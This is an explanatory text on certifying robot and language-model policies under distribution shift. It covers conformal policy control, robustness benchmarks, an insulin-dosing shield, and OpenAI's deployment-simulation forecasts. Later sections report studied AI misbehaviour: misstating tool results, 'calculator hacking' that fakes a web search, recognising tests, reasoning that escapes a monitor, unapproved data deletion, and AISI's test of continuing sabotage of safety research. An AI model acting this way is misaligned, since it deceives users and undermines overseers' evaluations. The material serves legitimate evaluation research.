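### Limiting how far a new policy can move

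Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, use importance weights to decide how much of a new policy to deploy. They begin with a safe policy and an optimised policy that performs better but may be unsafe. A cap β limits how many times more likely an action can be under the deployed policy than under the safe one. Raising β from a low value lets behaviour move further from the safe policy, until nearly everything the optimised policy would do is allowed.

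The engineers run the safe policy and record which actions break a constraint. They then reweight these records to estimate the risk at each cap, starting with the lowest. They stop when the estimated risk, with a conservative correction, exceeds the limit, and use the last cap that passed. This avoids picking a risky cap higher up whose estimate happens to look good. At deployment, the system draws actions from one policy and randomly rejects some so that the rest respect the cap. The same two policies can serve users with different risk limits without retraining.

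Prinster and colleagues tested their methods on three tasks. In medical question answering, their calibration method controlled the share of false claims more tightly than existing methods while retaining more of the true ones. In active learning, where a model chooses which data to collect next, policy control gave guarantees for finite samples, while earlier methods had guarantees only as the amount of data approached infinity. In the design of biological molecules, a moderate risk limit sometimes improved the results because the system wasted fewer trials on molecules that could not be made.

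These weights are more reliable than weights for starting states because a system can calculate exactly how likely each policy is to take an action. But the guarantee assumes that the environment and the distribution of situations in which the policy acts stay the same. At a new site, the engineers would also have to include w, which they can only estimate.

They can similarly limit w, though, by refusing some starts. If the customer's staff handled nine out of ten ramp deliveries, chosen at random, ramps would make up 4.1% of the robot's starts. The largest density ratio would fall from 30 to 4.1, and the effective size of the 1,000-episode sample would rise from 103 to about 656. The choice has to be random because if staff took the easy ramps themselves, the robot's ramp starts would be harder than the certified ones.

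### When to withhold a certificate

The weighted conformal method has a withholding rule built in. The infinite score gets the new start's own share of the weight, and if that share is more than α, the margin is infinite. The engineers should therefore withhold a guarantee for a start s when

w(s) / [w(s₁) + … + w(s_n) + w(s)] > α.

With 1,000 certified episodes, this share is 2.9% for a ramp start, 0.2% for a dock start and 0.06% for an aisle start. All three pass at α = 10%. At α = 1%, only ramp starts fail, and the engineers would need about 2,970 episodes from the old mix for them to pass. Passing only means that the margin is finite, so the engineers still need to check that the robot has room for it.

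A certificate covering the whole site should be based on an upper limit on the failure rate, calculated from the number of episodes and failures for each type of start. The calculation should count every start without a certified counterpart as a failure and add an allowance for errors in the estimated share of each type. If the total is higher than the acceptable failure rate, the certificate should be withheld, even if the weighted average is acceptable.

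With 1,000 clean episodes and a required rate of 1%, the robot fails this check at the customer's site, because the limit is 7.8% even if the engineers know the shares exactly. If staff handled all the ramp deliveries, the limit from the same episodes would fall to 0.93%. The engineers could then certify the robot for aisle and dock starts, as long as errors in the estimated shares added less than 0.07 percentage points.

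## Testing robots and game agents from new starts

Only ten of the 1,000 old episodes began on a ramp, too few to certify the warehouse robot for ramp starts. If the customer needs deliveries that start on ramps, the engineers have to test the robot there. Researchers have run similar tests on game agents and robot arms. Performance often fell sharply, and the size of the drop depended heavily on what the researchers changed.

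### Designing the test

Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two ways of altering a start: adding or removing something, and changing the value of something already present. They recommend basing the changes and their sizes on the variation expected at deployment. Starts recorded at the deployment site show what varies there, such as slope, load and wetness.

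Varying one condition at a time shows which condition causes failures. If every ramp start in a test also has a heavy load, engineers can't tell whether the ramp or the load caused a failure. They also need to test combinations that occur at the site, since a robot that handles ramps and heavy loads separately may still tip over when it carries a heavy load on a ramp.

Testers should increase the size of each change in steps, from values the robot already handles to slightly beyond the largest expected at the site. Suppose the customer's steepest ramp slopes at 6 degrees. A single test at 6 degrees would not distinguish a robot that starts to fail at 7 degrees from one that starts to fail at 12, though the first has far less margin for error.

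Some starts are hard for any policy. To account for this, the engineers can have a skilled operator drive the robot from the same starts, or train a second policy specifically for those starts. If the operator also drops 5% of loads on a ramp, more training may not bring the robot's drop rate much below that.

The number of test episodes needed depends on the claim. Certifying a failure rate below 1% takes 299 runs without a failure for each type of start that needs its own certificate. Estimating a failure rate to within ten percentage points at 95% confidence takes at most about 96 episodes, and to within five points about 384.

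If the engineers want one figure for the whole site, they should run most episodes from the starts that contribute most to its error. With nᵢ episodes from each type of start i, the estimated failure rate has variance

Σ qᵢ² fᵢ(1 − fᵢ)/nᵢ.

For a fixed total number of episodes, the standard error is smallest when nᵢ is proportional to qᵢ√[fᵢ(1 − fᵢ)]. Suppose we estimate from a pilot test that the robot fails in 0.5% of episodes starting in aisles, 2% of those starting at docks and 20% of those starting on ramps. Of 600 episodes, about 115 should then start in aisles, 92 at docks and 393 on ramps, which gives a standard error of 0.75 percentage points. Dividing the episodes in the customer's proportions gives 0.95 points, and dividing them in the certified proportions, which puts only six on ramps, gives 4.9 points.

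The engineers must also choose between testing more starts and repeating the same ones. With one episode per start, a success rate of 60% could mean that the robot always succeeds from 60% of starts, or that it succeeds 60% of the time from every start. Staff could take over at the failing starts in the first case, but couldn't predict which episodes would fail in the second. Running each start twice would distinguish the two cases, because the results would always agree in the first and would agree 52% of the time in the second.

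The results should list the number of starts, episodes and failures for each type of start, with a confidence interval. The Wilson interval works well even for small samples. If a share x of n episodes succeed, it is

[x + z²/(2n) ± z√(x(1 − x)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n),

where z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots*, give Wilson intervals for some of their simulated tests. Their model also completed 18 of 30 trials on a real two-armed robot. The success rate is 60%, but the interval runs from 42% to 75%.

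If a test covers seven types of start, the confidence interval for each type needs a level of about 99.3% to give 95% confidence that all seven intervals are right.

### Early evidence from video games

Some Atari games begin in the same state every time and respond to the same moves in the same way. A policy could therefore score well by memorizing one long sequence of moves. To check for this, researchers let a person play first and then give the policy control partway through the game. The states where the policy takes over are called *human starts*, and Nair and colleagues used them in 2015. Witty and colleagues point out that people may play for novelty or entertainment instead of points, so human starts don't necessarily resemble the states a policy will encounter at deployment.

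Witty and colleagues divide a game's states into three groups. *On-policy* states are those the trained policy reaches from its usual starts with more than some small probability. *Off-policy* states are those that only other policies reach from the same starts. *Unreachable* states are valid states that no policy can reach from those starts. A policy may have visited off-policy states during training, when it was still exploring, but it can't have visited unreachable ones. Unreachable states therefore test generalisation even when the tester has no access to the training records.

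Witty and colleagues applied this scheme to Amidar, a game in which the player earns points by covering the line segments of a grid while avoiding five enemies. The agent was a deep Q-network, which estimates the future reward of each move from the screen's pixels and picks the move with the highest estimate. To produce off-policy states, they used human starts, states from other agents' games, and states reached by interrupting the agent with 10 or 20 random moves. The human starts came from 75 recordings of play by four people, and the agent took over after 100 to 900 steps. For unreachable states, they built their own version of the game, which let them remove enemies, shift an enemy along its path, add a segment, fill in up to four segments in advance, or start the player somewhere else.

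Small changes had large effects. In one example, filling in a single segment cut the agent's reward to about a tenth, even though it left the agent with less to do. Filling in segments and moving the player caused the worst results. The agent mostly stood still and often covered no segments before the episode ended.

Witty and colleagues also trained separate agents on each altered version of the game. An agent trained with random player positions earned 90% of the reward that the original agent earned in the normal game, and one trained with filled segments earned 77%, so these starts were not especially hard for agents trained on them. An agent trained with enemies removed earned only 14%, so a low score in that version is weaker evidence of poor generalisation.

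The original agent consistently overestimated its future reward in off-policy and unreachable states, while its errors in the normal game were small and balanced. Engineers therefore can't rely on a policy's own value estimates to detect a bad start. This evidence comes from one game and one older type of network, but later tests on robot arms showed similar weaknesses.

### LIBERO-Plus

LIBERO is a benchmark of 40 simulated tabletop tasks for a robot arm, such as picking up a can and putting it in a basket. By 2025, several vision-language-action models succeeded in more than 95% of its standard episodes. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether ten models could still do the tasks after changes to seven conditions. The table gives the models' average success rate under each change.

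| Condition | What changed | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Standard test | Nothing | 90.6% |
| Camera view | Distance, position around the scene, or angle | 28.5% |
| Robot's initial state | Joint positions of the arm | 30.5% |
| Sensor noise | Blur, fog or distortion in the images | 50.8% |
| Object layout | Extra objects, or a moved target | 60.9% |
| Lighting | Colour, direction, highlights or shadows | 61.0% |
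| Instruction | Longer or indirect wording | 65.3% |
| Background | Textures of the room or table | 67.5% |

Fei and colleagues report that, in the worst cases, success rates fell from 95% to below 30% under modest changes to the camera view or the robot's initial state. A model called π0 succeeded in 94.2% of standard episodes, 15.8% with a changed camera view and 6.6% when the arm started in a different position. OpenVLA-OFT, an improved version of OpenVLA, did better, succeeding in 97.1%, 59.7% and 37.2% respectively.

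The changes shifted the arm's joint positions by 0.1 to 0.5. Simulators usually measure joint angles in radians, so the largest shift would be about 29 degrees. If the standard test never uses such positions, a 97% score on it gives no useful limit on the failure rate when the arm starts in them.

A changed camera view affects every image in an episode. A changed arm position directly affects only the start, and in principle the arm could move back to a familiar position and continue from there. But the two changes caused similar average losses, so the models were evidently poor at returning to familiar positions. One explanation is the drift that Spencer and colleagues describe, in which a wrong first move can lead to states even further from the demonstrations.

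A camera on the arm's wrist helped OpenVLA-OFT when the view of the scene changed, but not when the arm's starting position changed. With a changed view, the version with the wrist camera succeeded in 59.7% of episodes, compared with 16.8% for the version without it. From changed arm positions, the version with the camera did slightly worse, at 37.2% compared with 43.7%.

Moving the target object also sharply reduced most models' performance, though some still performed well when extra objects were added. Fei and colleagues conclude that the models had partly memorised where objects were. The fairly good results with reworded instructions are misleading for a similar reason. On one group of tasks, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well with no instruction at all, and when the researchers asked for a different object in the same scene, its success rate fell to nearly zero. It usually still picked up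 the original object.

Testing each change separately overestimates how well a policy handles changes together. If two changes acted independently, a policy that kept 80% of its successes under each one alone would keep 80% of 80%, or 64%, under both. Fei and colleagues tested pairs of changes on OpenVLA-OFT, with 2,000 trials for each pair, and found consistently fewer successes than independence would predict.

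The published benchmark is slightly harder than the set of changes behind the table. Fei and colleagues generated 14,000 altered tasks and removed those that all or most of their baseline models could solve, which left 10,030. On this final set, the ten models' average success from changed arm positions is 26.6% instead of 30.5%. The filtering helps to tell good models apart, but it makes the scores less useful for estimating success at a real site, where easy starts also occur.

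The benchmark also has five difficulty levels, based on how many of four reference models solved a task. The hardest level contains the tasks that none of the four solved. These levels are useful for comparing new models, but engineers can't use them to determine how far an arm can be from its usual position before failures become common. For that, they would need results grouped by the size of the shift.

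### Later models

Newer models generally do better when the robot's arm starts in a changed position, but their standard scores don't reliably predict how much better. The table compares π0.5, from 2025, with four models from 2026. The last column gives success on a related benchmark, LIBERO-Pro, when objects have swapped places.

| Model | Standard test | Changed arm position | Changed camera view | Swapped objects |
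|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial Forcing | 98.5% | 37.9% | 56.9% | 2.1% |
| FastWAM | 97.6% | 46.3% | 16.0% | 0.1% |
| ABot-M0, retrained | 96.8% | 60.8% | 65.7% | – |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 73.6% | 78.4% | 20.9% |
| E0.5 | 98.9% | 83.7% | 84.4% | 23.1% |

In *RoboSeed*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) retrained ABot-M0 with a substitute vision-language component. The retrained model succeeded in 1,935 of 2,000 standard episodes (96.75%) and in 942 of 1,550 episodes that started from changed arm positions (60.77%). A version with extensive training on other robot data did somewhat better, at 98.6% and 67.9%.

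The other results in the table come from *E0.5* (2026), by X-Era AI Lab. The lab's model, also called E0.5, learns to predict the three-dimensional layout of the scene at the end of each planned sequence of actions. It had the highest success rate from changed arm positions, 83.74%, but it still failed about 15 times as often as in the standard test (16.3% compared with 1.1%).

The 95% Wilson interval for ABot-M0's 60.77% is narrow, from 58.3% to 63.2%, because there were 1,550 episodes. But the episodes are variants of only 40 tasks, and results within a task tend to be similar. If their correlation were 0.1, the 1,550 episodes would be equivalent to about 325 independent ones, and the margin of error would be about ±5 percentage points instead of ±2.4. Ma and colleagues also ran each variant only once, so they can't tell whether the failures come from particular starts or from chance.

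E0.5's results also show that success with one kind of new start doesn't guarantee success with another. The model handled most changed arm positions but succeeded in only 23% of episodes when objects had swapped places. On a real robot, it placed a computer mouse correctly in nine of ten trials with randomised mouse positions. That is encouraging, but with so few trials the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is 60% to 98%.

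In November 2026, Tang and colleagues released a general reasoning model that they had trained to control a robot by trial and error in simulation, without demonstrations. It succeeded in 74.4% of standard LIBERO episodes, well below the models in the table, but lost only 12.2 percentage points across all the changes in LIBERO-Plus. When objects swapped places, it still succeeded in 57.5% of episodes, while π0.5, which had learned from demonstrations of every LIBERO task, fell to about 21%. Tang and colleagues' model would therefore be the best choice among these for a site where objects often change places, even though its standard score was the lowest.

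All of these figures measure whether the robot completed its task, not whether it did any harm. A robot that stops in front of a crate counts as a failure even though it harmed nothing, and one that delivers the crate after hitting a shelf may count as a success. Engineers who need a safety certificate should record collisions, dropped loads and dangerous forces separately from unfinished tasks.

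### A safety test on unseen patients

Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, studied policies that recommend insulin doses and meals to simulated people with diabetes. They trained the policies with eight algorithms designed to maximize reward while keeping a safety cost within a limit. Each policy trained on one simulated patient, then treated nine others from the same age group for seven simulated days without further training.

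One measure was *time in range*, the share of time that a patient's blood glucose stays between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre. Another was a risk index that rises when glucose is dangerously low or high. Kwon and colleagues counted a policy as safe if time in range was above 80% and the risk index was below 5.

Seven of the eight algorithms met both requirements on average when tested on the patients they had trained on, but all seven failed both on unseen patients. Their time in range fell by 8 to 13 percentage points. A ten-point drop means 2.4 more hours a day outside the healthy range. The eighth algorithm kept glucose in range less than 40% of the time for both groups.

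The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of new starting states. The simulated patients differ mainly in how their bodies respond to insulin and absorb food, which is a change of dynamics. Their usual glucose levels also differ, so their starting states do too. Researchers could separate the two effects by starting the original patient at the new patients' glucose levels, and the new patients at the original patient's level.

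Each policy had trained on only one patient, so the ratio bound would give no guarantee for new patients, even if physiology counted as part of the state and each new patient was therefore a new start.

Kwon and colleagues then added a shield that checks the policy's recommendations during treatment. Galesloot and colleagues' shield restricted a policy while it learned from a log, whereas this one leaves the trained policy unchanged. It works in four steps:

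1. Take the insulin doses that the policy is most likely to recommend, and pair each with every available meal size.
2. Predict the patient's glucose over the next two hours for each pair, using a model that adapts to the patient's recent readings.
3. Lower the probability of any pair that would take glucose too low or too high.
4. Choose an action using the adjusted probabilities.

The shield also recommends emergency carbohydrates and blocks insulin when glucose falls below 60.

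The largest gains were for type 2 patients with insulin pumps, whose time in range rose from 81.5% to 95.1% under an algorithm called CPO and from 78.8% to 93.0% under another called PPO-Lag. Across all three groups (type 1, and type 2 with and without a pump), the shield added an average of about 6 percentage points for the seven algorithms that had worked on their original patients. Those algorithms had lost about 10 points on unseen patients. Among type 2 patients without pumps, the shield made glucose levels swing more widely under three of the algorithms.

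Kwon and colleagues prove that if the model has at most probability α of overestimating glucose by more than ε at some point in the prediction period, then an action whose predicted glucose stays at or above 70 + ε keeps real glucose at or above 70 with probability at least 1 − α. They set ε to 10, so the shield's threshold is 80. But the guarantee applies only if the model is accurate enough for the new patient. It also covers only one decision at a time, and the shield makes risky actions less likely without ruling them out. When glucose is between 60 and 80, the shield stops checking predictions, because small errors in that range had led it to recommend carbohydrates too often.

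A badly designed shield can worsen results. Kwon and colleagues also tested a shield with fixed rules, and it often reduced the time glucose stayed in its target range. It corrected high glucose with large insulin doses, which drove glucose too low and led to extra meals, and the cycle then repeated.

### Comparing repairs

Training on altered conditions can help a great deal, but mainly with the conditions included in the new data. Fei and colleagues replayed recorded arm movements in altered scenes and retrained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful runs. These runs included changed camera views but no changed arm positions. The retrained model's success rate rose from 55.6% to 92.8% with changed camera views, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% from changed arm positions.

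Engineers can collect new training data by replaying old movements when only the camera has moved, because the same movements still complete the task. But an old movement may miss the object if the arm starts in a different position, so engineers usually need new demonstrations, expert corrections as in DAgger, or trial and error in a simulator.

Two results for ABot-M0 suggest that data from randomised scenes can be worth collecting. On RoboTwin, a benchmark for two-armed robots, a version trained only on tidy scenes succeeded in 57.4% of episodes in tidy scenes and 30.4% in randomised ones. Ma and colleagues' version, trained on both kinds of scene, succeeded in 85.9% and 85.1% respectively. The comparison isn't controlled, since their version also had about 11 times as many demonstrations and the test software may have differed.

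Wider exploration takes less work because engineers don't need to know the new starts in advance. Witty and colleagues trained one Amidar agent with 50 random moves at the beginning of each episode, which spread its training over more states, much as a wider restart distribution would. It earned nearly twice as much reward as the ordinary agent from human starts and from unreachable states, and it did better in every condition tested. Longer training, by contrast, slightly reduced performance in altered games while improving it in the normal one. Random moves are less suitable for a physical robot, which could damage itself or its surroundings.

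Trial-and-error training may also explain why Tang and colleagues' model handled swapped objects well. But their model differs from π0.5 in other ways, including that it writes out long reasoning before each move. With the reasoning set to low effort, its success rate on the standard test fell from 74.4% to 21.9%. Even on very fast hardware, reasoning at the higher setting takes about four seconds per move, which is too slow for a robot that must react to a slipping load.

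Engineers can also leave the policy unchanged and use a separate planner to bring the robot back to a familiar state before the policy takes over. If a robot arm starts in an unusual position, an ordinary motion controller might move the joints back to their usual angles. If this always worked and disturbed nothing on the table, the policy should succeed about as often from changed arm positions as from the standard one. Moving the arm doesn't undo other changes, such as a moved camera or swapped objects.

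In the warehouse, a planner could drive the robot from a ramp to the nearest aisle, stop it there and then start the certified policy. Suppose the planner fails on 2% of ramp starts and otherwise leaves the robot in states that match the certified aisle starts. Ramps make up 30% of deliveries, so the planner's failures add 0.6 percentage points to the total failure rate. The policy now starts only in aisles and at docks, and the largest density ratio is 2.22, for docks. A 1% certificate therefore limits the total failure rate to 0.6% + 2.2% = 2.8%, compared with a limit of 30% without the planner.

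This calculation depends on the planner's failure rate, which the engineers would have to measure from real ramp starts. They would need 149 runs without a failure to show at 95% confidence that the rate is below 2%. They would also have to check the handover, because a robot that arrives in the aisle still moving, or with a load that shifted on the way down, isn't in a certified starting state.

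## Testing language models on the conversations they will enter

Developers of language models can take starting states from conversation logs, which contain the text that a model had to answer. Engineers testing a robot have to set up each new start in a simulator or on a real floor. The *conversation prefix* is the part of a conversation that already exists when the model must reply, usually everything through the user's latest message. The prefix serves as the starting state, and the reply is the episode. Each token, or short piece of text, that the model writes is an action, and the state after it is the prefix plus everything the model has written so far.

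In the notation used for the robot, f(s) is the chance that the reply to prefix s breaks a rule, p is the mix of prefixes in the test, and q is the mix after release.

The comparison with a robot is loose, partly because a transcript may not be the whole state. If the model can search the web or edit files, the result of an action depends on pages and files that the transcript doesn't contain. Two identical transcripts can then lead to different outcomes, just as two identical positions can when the robot's state leaves out moisture.

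The model's earlier replies also shape the prefixes it starts from. A user's fifth message usually responds to four earlier replies, so replacing the model changes q even if the same people bring the same problems. Long prefixes almost never repeat, so developers can't calculate a density ratio by counting how often each one occurs. They have to group prefixes into types or estimate the ratio with a classifier.

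### Simulating a deployment

In June 2026, OpenAI researchers published a test that uses real prefixes on a large scale. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from the old model's traffic, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, in a setting as close as possible to the live product.
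3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Fix a grading instruction for each kind of misbehaviour, have another model grade the replies, and use the share of failures as the forecast.
5. After release, grade real replies in the same way and compare the results with the forecast.

The first four steps estimate the new model's failure rate under p, and the last step measures it under q. Nothing in the method limits how much the two rates can differ. The method relies on p and q being close, and the last step shows whether they were close enough. The simulation covers one reply per prefix because preliminary experiments with several turns didn't noticeably improve the estimates.

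Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of ChatGPT's reasoning models (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, of which eleven concern harmful content, such as harassment or encouraging emotional dependence, and the others mostly concern dishonesty, such as claiming to have finished a task. The sample includes only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and it leaves out business customers and conversations with attached files. The forecasts therefore apply most directly to the kinds of conversations sampled.

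The forecasts for the earlier releases were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts before the release in March, then improved the simulation and froze revised forecasts on April 20, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

### How accurate the forecasts were

One comparison used a set of hard prompts, which OpenAI selects from real conversations because earlier models handled them badly. Developers might expect a new model that does worse than the old one on these prompts to do worse after release too. Among harmful-content categories, 13 rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next. The simulation predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%), and the hard prompts predicted 7 (54%).

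Three of the hard prompts' six errors concerned extremist content. No model had failed any of those prompts, so the scores could not be used to predict a change in either direction. Even so, the simulation was right in five cases where the hard prompts were wrong, and the reverse never happened. Thirteen changes are a small sample, and the 95% Wilson interval for the simulation's accuracy runs from 67% to 99%.

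The simulation did not beat a much simpler forecast that every rate would stay the same. For GPT-5.4, it was more accurate than that forecast in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score across all 20 was no better. The score measured how likely each forecast made the observed counts. In many categories, the new model misbehaved about as often as the old one, so there was little change to predict.

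The simulation did better in eight of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the nine that changed less. Selecting the large changes after the fact favours the simulation somewhat, because a forecast of no change must be badly wrong in those categories. Developers don't know before a release which categories will change that much.

The table shows some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, as failures per 100,000 replies.

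| Behaviour | Old model's rate | Forecast | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for misstated tool results would have been useful, since it anticipated that the rate would triple. The forecast for *calculator hacking*, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search, was 21 times too low. The simulation predicted that this behaviour would nearly disappear, but it became three times as common.

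According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median error across forecasts was a factor of 1.5. That is accurate enough to rank most problems by frequency, but an occasional 21-fold error makes it risky to base a release decision on any single predicted rate.

Calculator hacking is also the only behaviour on which the search for unlisted problems has been tested. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues report that their automated search of simulated replies would have found it before that release. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one fairly common behaviour, and the search was retrospective.

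### Separating new prefixes from an unfaithful test

A forecast can fail because the prefixes changed or because the simulation did not behave like the real product. To separate the two causes, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 answer prefixes from its own deployment. Let r(5.2) be its simulated failure rate on prefixes from GPT-5.2's traffic, and r(5.4) its simulated rate on prefixes from its own. Then

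forecast / observed = [r(5.2) / r(5.4)] × [r(5.4) / observed].

In the first ratio, the model and the test environment stay the same and only the prefixes differ. In the second, the prefixes come from the right deployment, so any remaining gap reflects how the simulation was run. The two errors can partly cancel if one makes the forecast too high and the other too low.

Changing the prefixes altered the rate by a factor of at most about 2.5 in any category. This can explain only a small part of the 21-fold error for calculator hacking, so the environment must have made the estimate at least eight times too low. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was a difference between the software that generated the simulated replies and the live product's software, and they have since corrected it.

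In the robot's case, an error like this would be a change in dynamics. Engineers could not remove it by reweighting the prefixes, as they do with old robot episodes, because the same prefix leads to different behaviour in the test and in the product.

The 2.5-fold figure is reassuring about one pair of similar models a few months apart, but it covers only 20 known categories, and the next release could exceed it. It also gives little information about the largest density ratio. If a type of prefix became 100 times more common but the model failed on it no more often than on others, none of the 20 rates would change.

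Conversation prefixes can also shift without a new model. Misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week within one deployment than between releases. Some of that variation may come from updates to the model's standing instructions. If most of it comes from users, developers should sample the latest traffic instead of averaging over several months.

### Public conversations as a substitute

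Outside researchers can't sample private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) examine whether such researchers can instead use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations. Its users had free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024 and agreed to the release of their transcripts. About two-thirds of the conversations in the sample have only one or two user messages, and in 3% the user only says hello.

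Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each answer 100,000 WildChat prefixes. Failure rates forecast from these answers were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private traffic. The WildChat forecasts also correctly picked which of two models would misbehave less in 64% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. Prefixes two or three years out of date therefore still helped predict current failure rates, probably because many failures depend more on the model than on the details of the conversation.

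WildChat works less well for *agents*, models that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps. Sheahan and Carroll single out six categories linked to this kind of work, including inventing tool results and falsely claiming to have finished a task. They report errors about 37 times as large in these categories as in the others. This is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6-fold across all the dishonesty categories, so they probably averaged the two figures differently. It still makes sense that the errors are larger for agentic work, because old chat transcripts contain few of the states an agent enters.

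Outside researchers usually can't read a model's private reasoning either. When Williams and colleagues hid it from the grader, the average WildChat error for the dishonesty categories rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, but the difference was not statistically significant. Hiding the reasoning matters more when the grader has to judge intent. In Sheahan and Carroll's analysis, errors for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

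Sheahan and Carroll also ranked 15 models from four companies by how often another model found anything wrong with their replies to 10,000 WildChat prefixes. Eleven of these models also appeared in a ranking based on invented high-stakes scenarios, and the two rankings put them in almost the same order. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that ordinary conversations may reveal something about behaviour in dangerous ones, or that the high-stakes scores may mostly reflect ordinary faults such as poor handling of uncertainty. The second explanation would make both tests less informative about rare, serious failures.

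### When a model can recognise a test

Real prefixes also have the advantage of looking like real use. A model that recognises tests could behave well in them and badly elsewhere. The test prefixes are then starting states that the model can distinguish from those in real use, so good results on them provide little evidence about how it will behave in deployment.

Williams and colleagues used three measures of whether GPT-5.2 recognized that it was being tested. In one, a separate copy of the model read each complete transcript and judged whether it came from a test. In the other two, a monitor looked for signs of this recognition in the model's own reasoning. The table compares real and simulated traffic with tests for scheming and for cheating on tasks.

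| Measure | Real traffic | Simulated traffic | Alignment tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript judged to be a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 99.99–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% |
| Reasoning concerns grading or oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 62–76% |

Ordinary tests of ability were almost as easy to recognise. The detector labelled at least 98.9% of transcripts as tests in every group of these tests, often because of clues such as exam-style questions.

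The total variation distance between two distributions is at least the difference between the probabilities they give any single event. The detector labels at least 98.9% of conventional evaluation transcripts as tests, compared with 5.4% of real traffic, so the distance is at least 0.935. The total variation bound would then add at least 93.5 percentage points to any failure rate certified on such evaluations, which makes the bound useless.

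The nearly equal rates for real and simulated traffic mean only that one detector found little difference between them. Another detector might find more, as with the two-sample tests for robot starts.

Realistic tests are harder to build for agents, because a single task can involve hundreds of tool calls, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues used another language model to simulate the tool results. At first, a judge comparing a real run with a simulated one mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time. They then gave the simulating model the original run, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool results, and read-only access to outside services. The rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected if the judge could not tell the runs apart.

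A later use of the method shows that the simulations can become less realistic. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without approval, compared with 73 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from a mix of models. The judge picked the simulated run as real 42.6% of the time.

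When OpenAI's researchers left out tasks where either model showed awareness of being tested, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than its predecessor. That makes it less likely that recognising the test explains the improvement, although a model can recognise a test without mentioning it in writing. The monitor also relies on written reasoning, and OpenAI reports that Astra's reasoning is less likely than its predecessor's to contain incriminating information. Some of the fall in flags could therefore come from the monitor missing misbehaviour.

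### Rare failures and new uses

A simulation can find a failure only if its sample includes a prefix that triggers it. OpenAI does not expect the method, at the scale it used, to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a sample of 200,000 messages would contain one case on average, but would have a 37% chance of containing none.

Williams and colleagues consider a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations has less than a 10% chance of including it, and developers would need about 30 million for a 95% chance. They can reduce the required sample by choosing prefixes that are more likely to lead to the failure and then reweighting the results, but they must know what kind of prefix to look for.

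The search for unlisted misbehaviour has a similar limit. Williams and colleagues searched about 700,000 conversations from GPT-5.4's deployment, found no new type of misbehaviour, and concluded that no such type occurred in more than about 0.003% of replies. A type that occurred at that rate would appear 20 times on average, with about a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. Allowing for up to ten unknown types raises the total chance of error to 5%. The calculation assumes that the automated search never misses a type that appears ten or more times, which nobody has shown.

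Tests on old conversations also miss failures in new uses. If a release adds a tool that the old model lacked, no old prefix involves that tool, so a larger sample of old conversations won't help. If people use the tool in 1% of messages and, in the worst case, every reply to those messages is a failure, the tool adds 1,000 failures per 100,000 messages, about 28 times the observed rate of calculator hacking. World events, seasonal changes and more ambitious requests can also lead to conversations that the old ones don't cover.

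Reweighting can't fill this gap either, because the log has no examples of the missing prefixes to weight. Developers can instead write test conversations for the new tool, release it to a small group first, and compare new prefixes with the old ones as the new ones arrive.

### Starting from a task that has already gone wrong

Some important starting states are too rare to sample but easy to construct, such as an agent taking over a task from another model that had begun to do something harmful. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built starting states of this kind for *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* (April 2026). Each of four Claude models, made by Anthropic, acted as a research agent inside an imaginary AI company in a suite of 297 scenarios.

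In the ordinary test, the model began a safety research task from scratch, and the institute looked for attempts to sabotage the task and found none. In the *continuation* test, another model first generated realistic task histories containing reasoning and actions aimed at sabotage. The institute cut each history off at various points and presented it to the tested model as the model's own past work. The tested model could then report and correct the problem or continue the sabotage.

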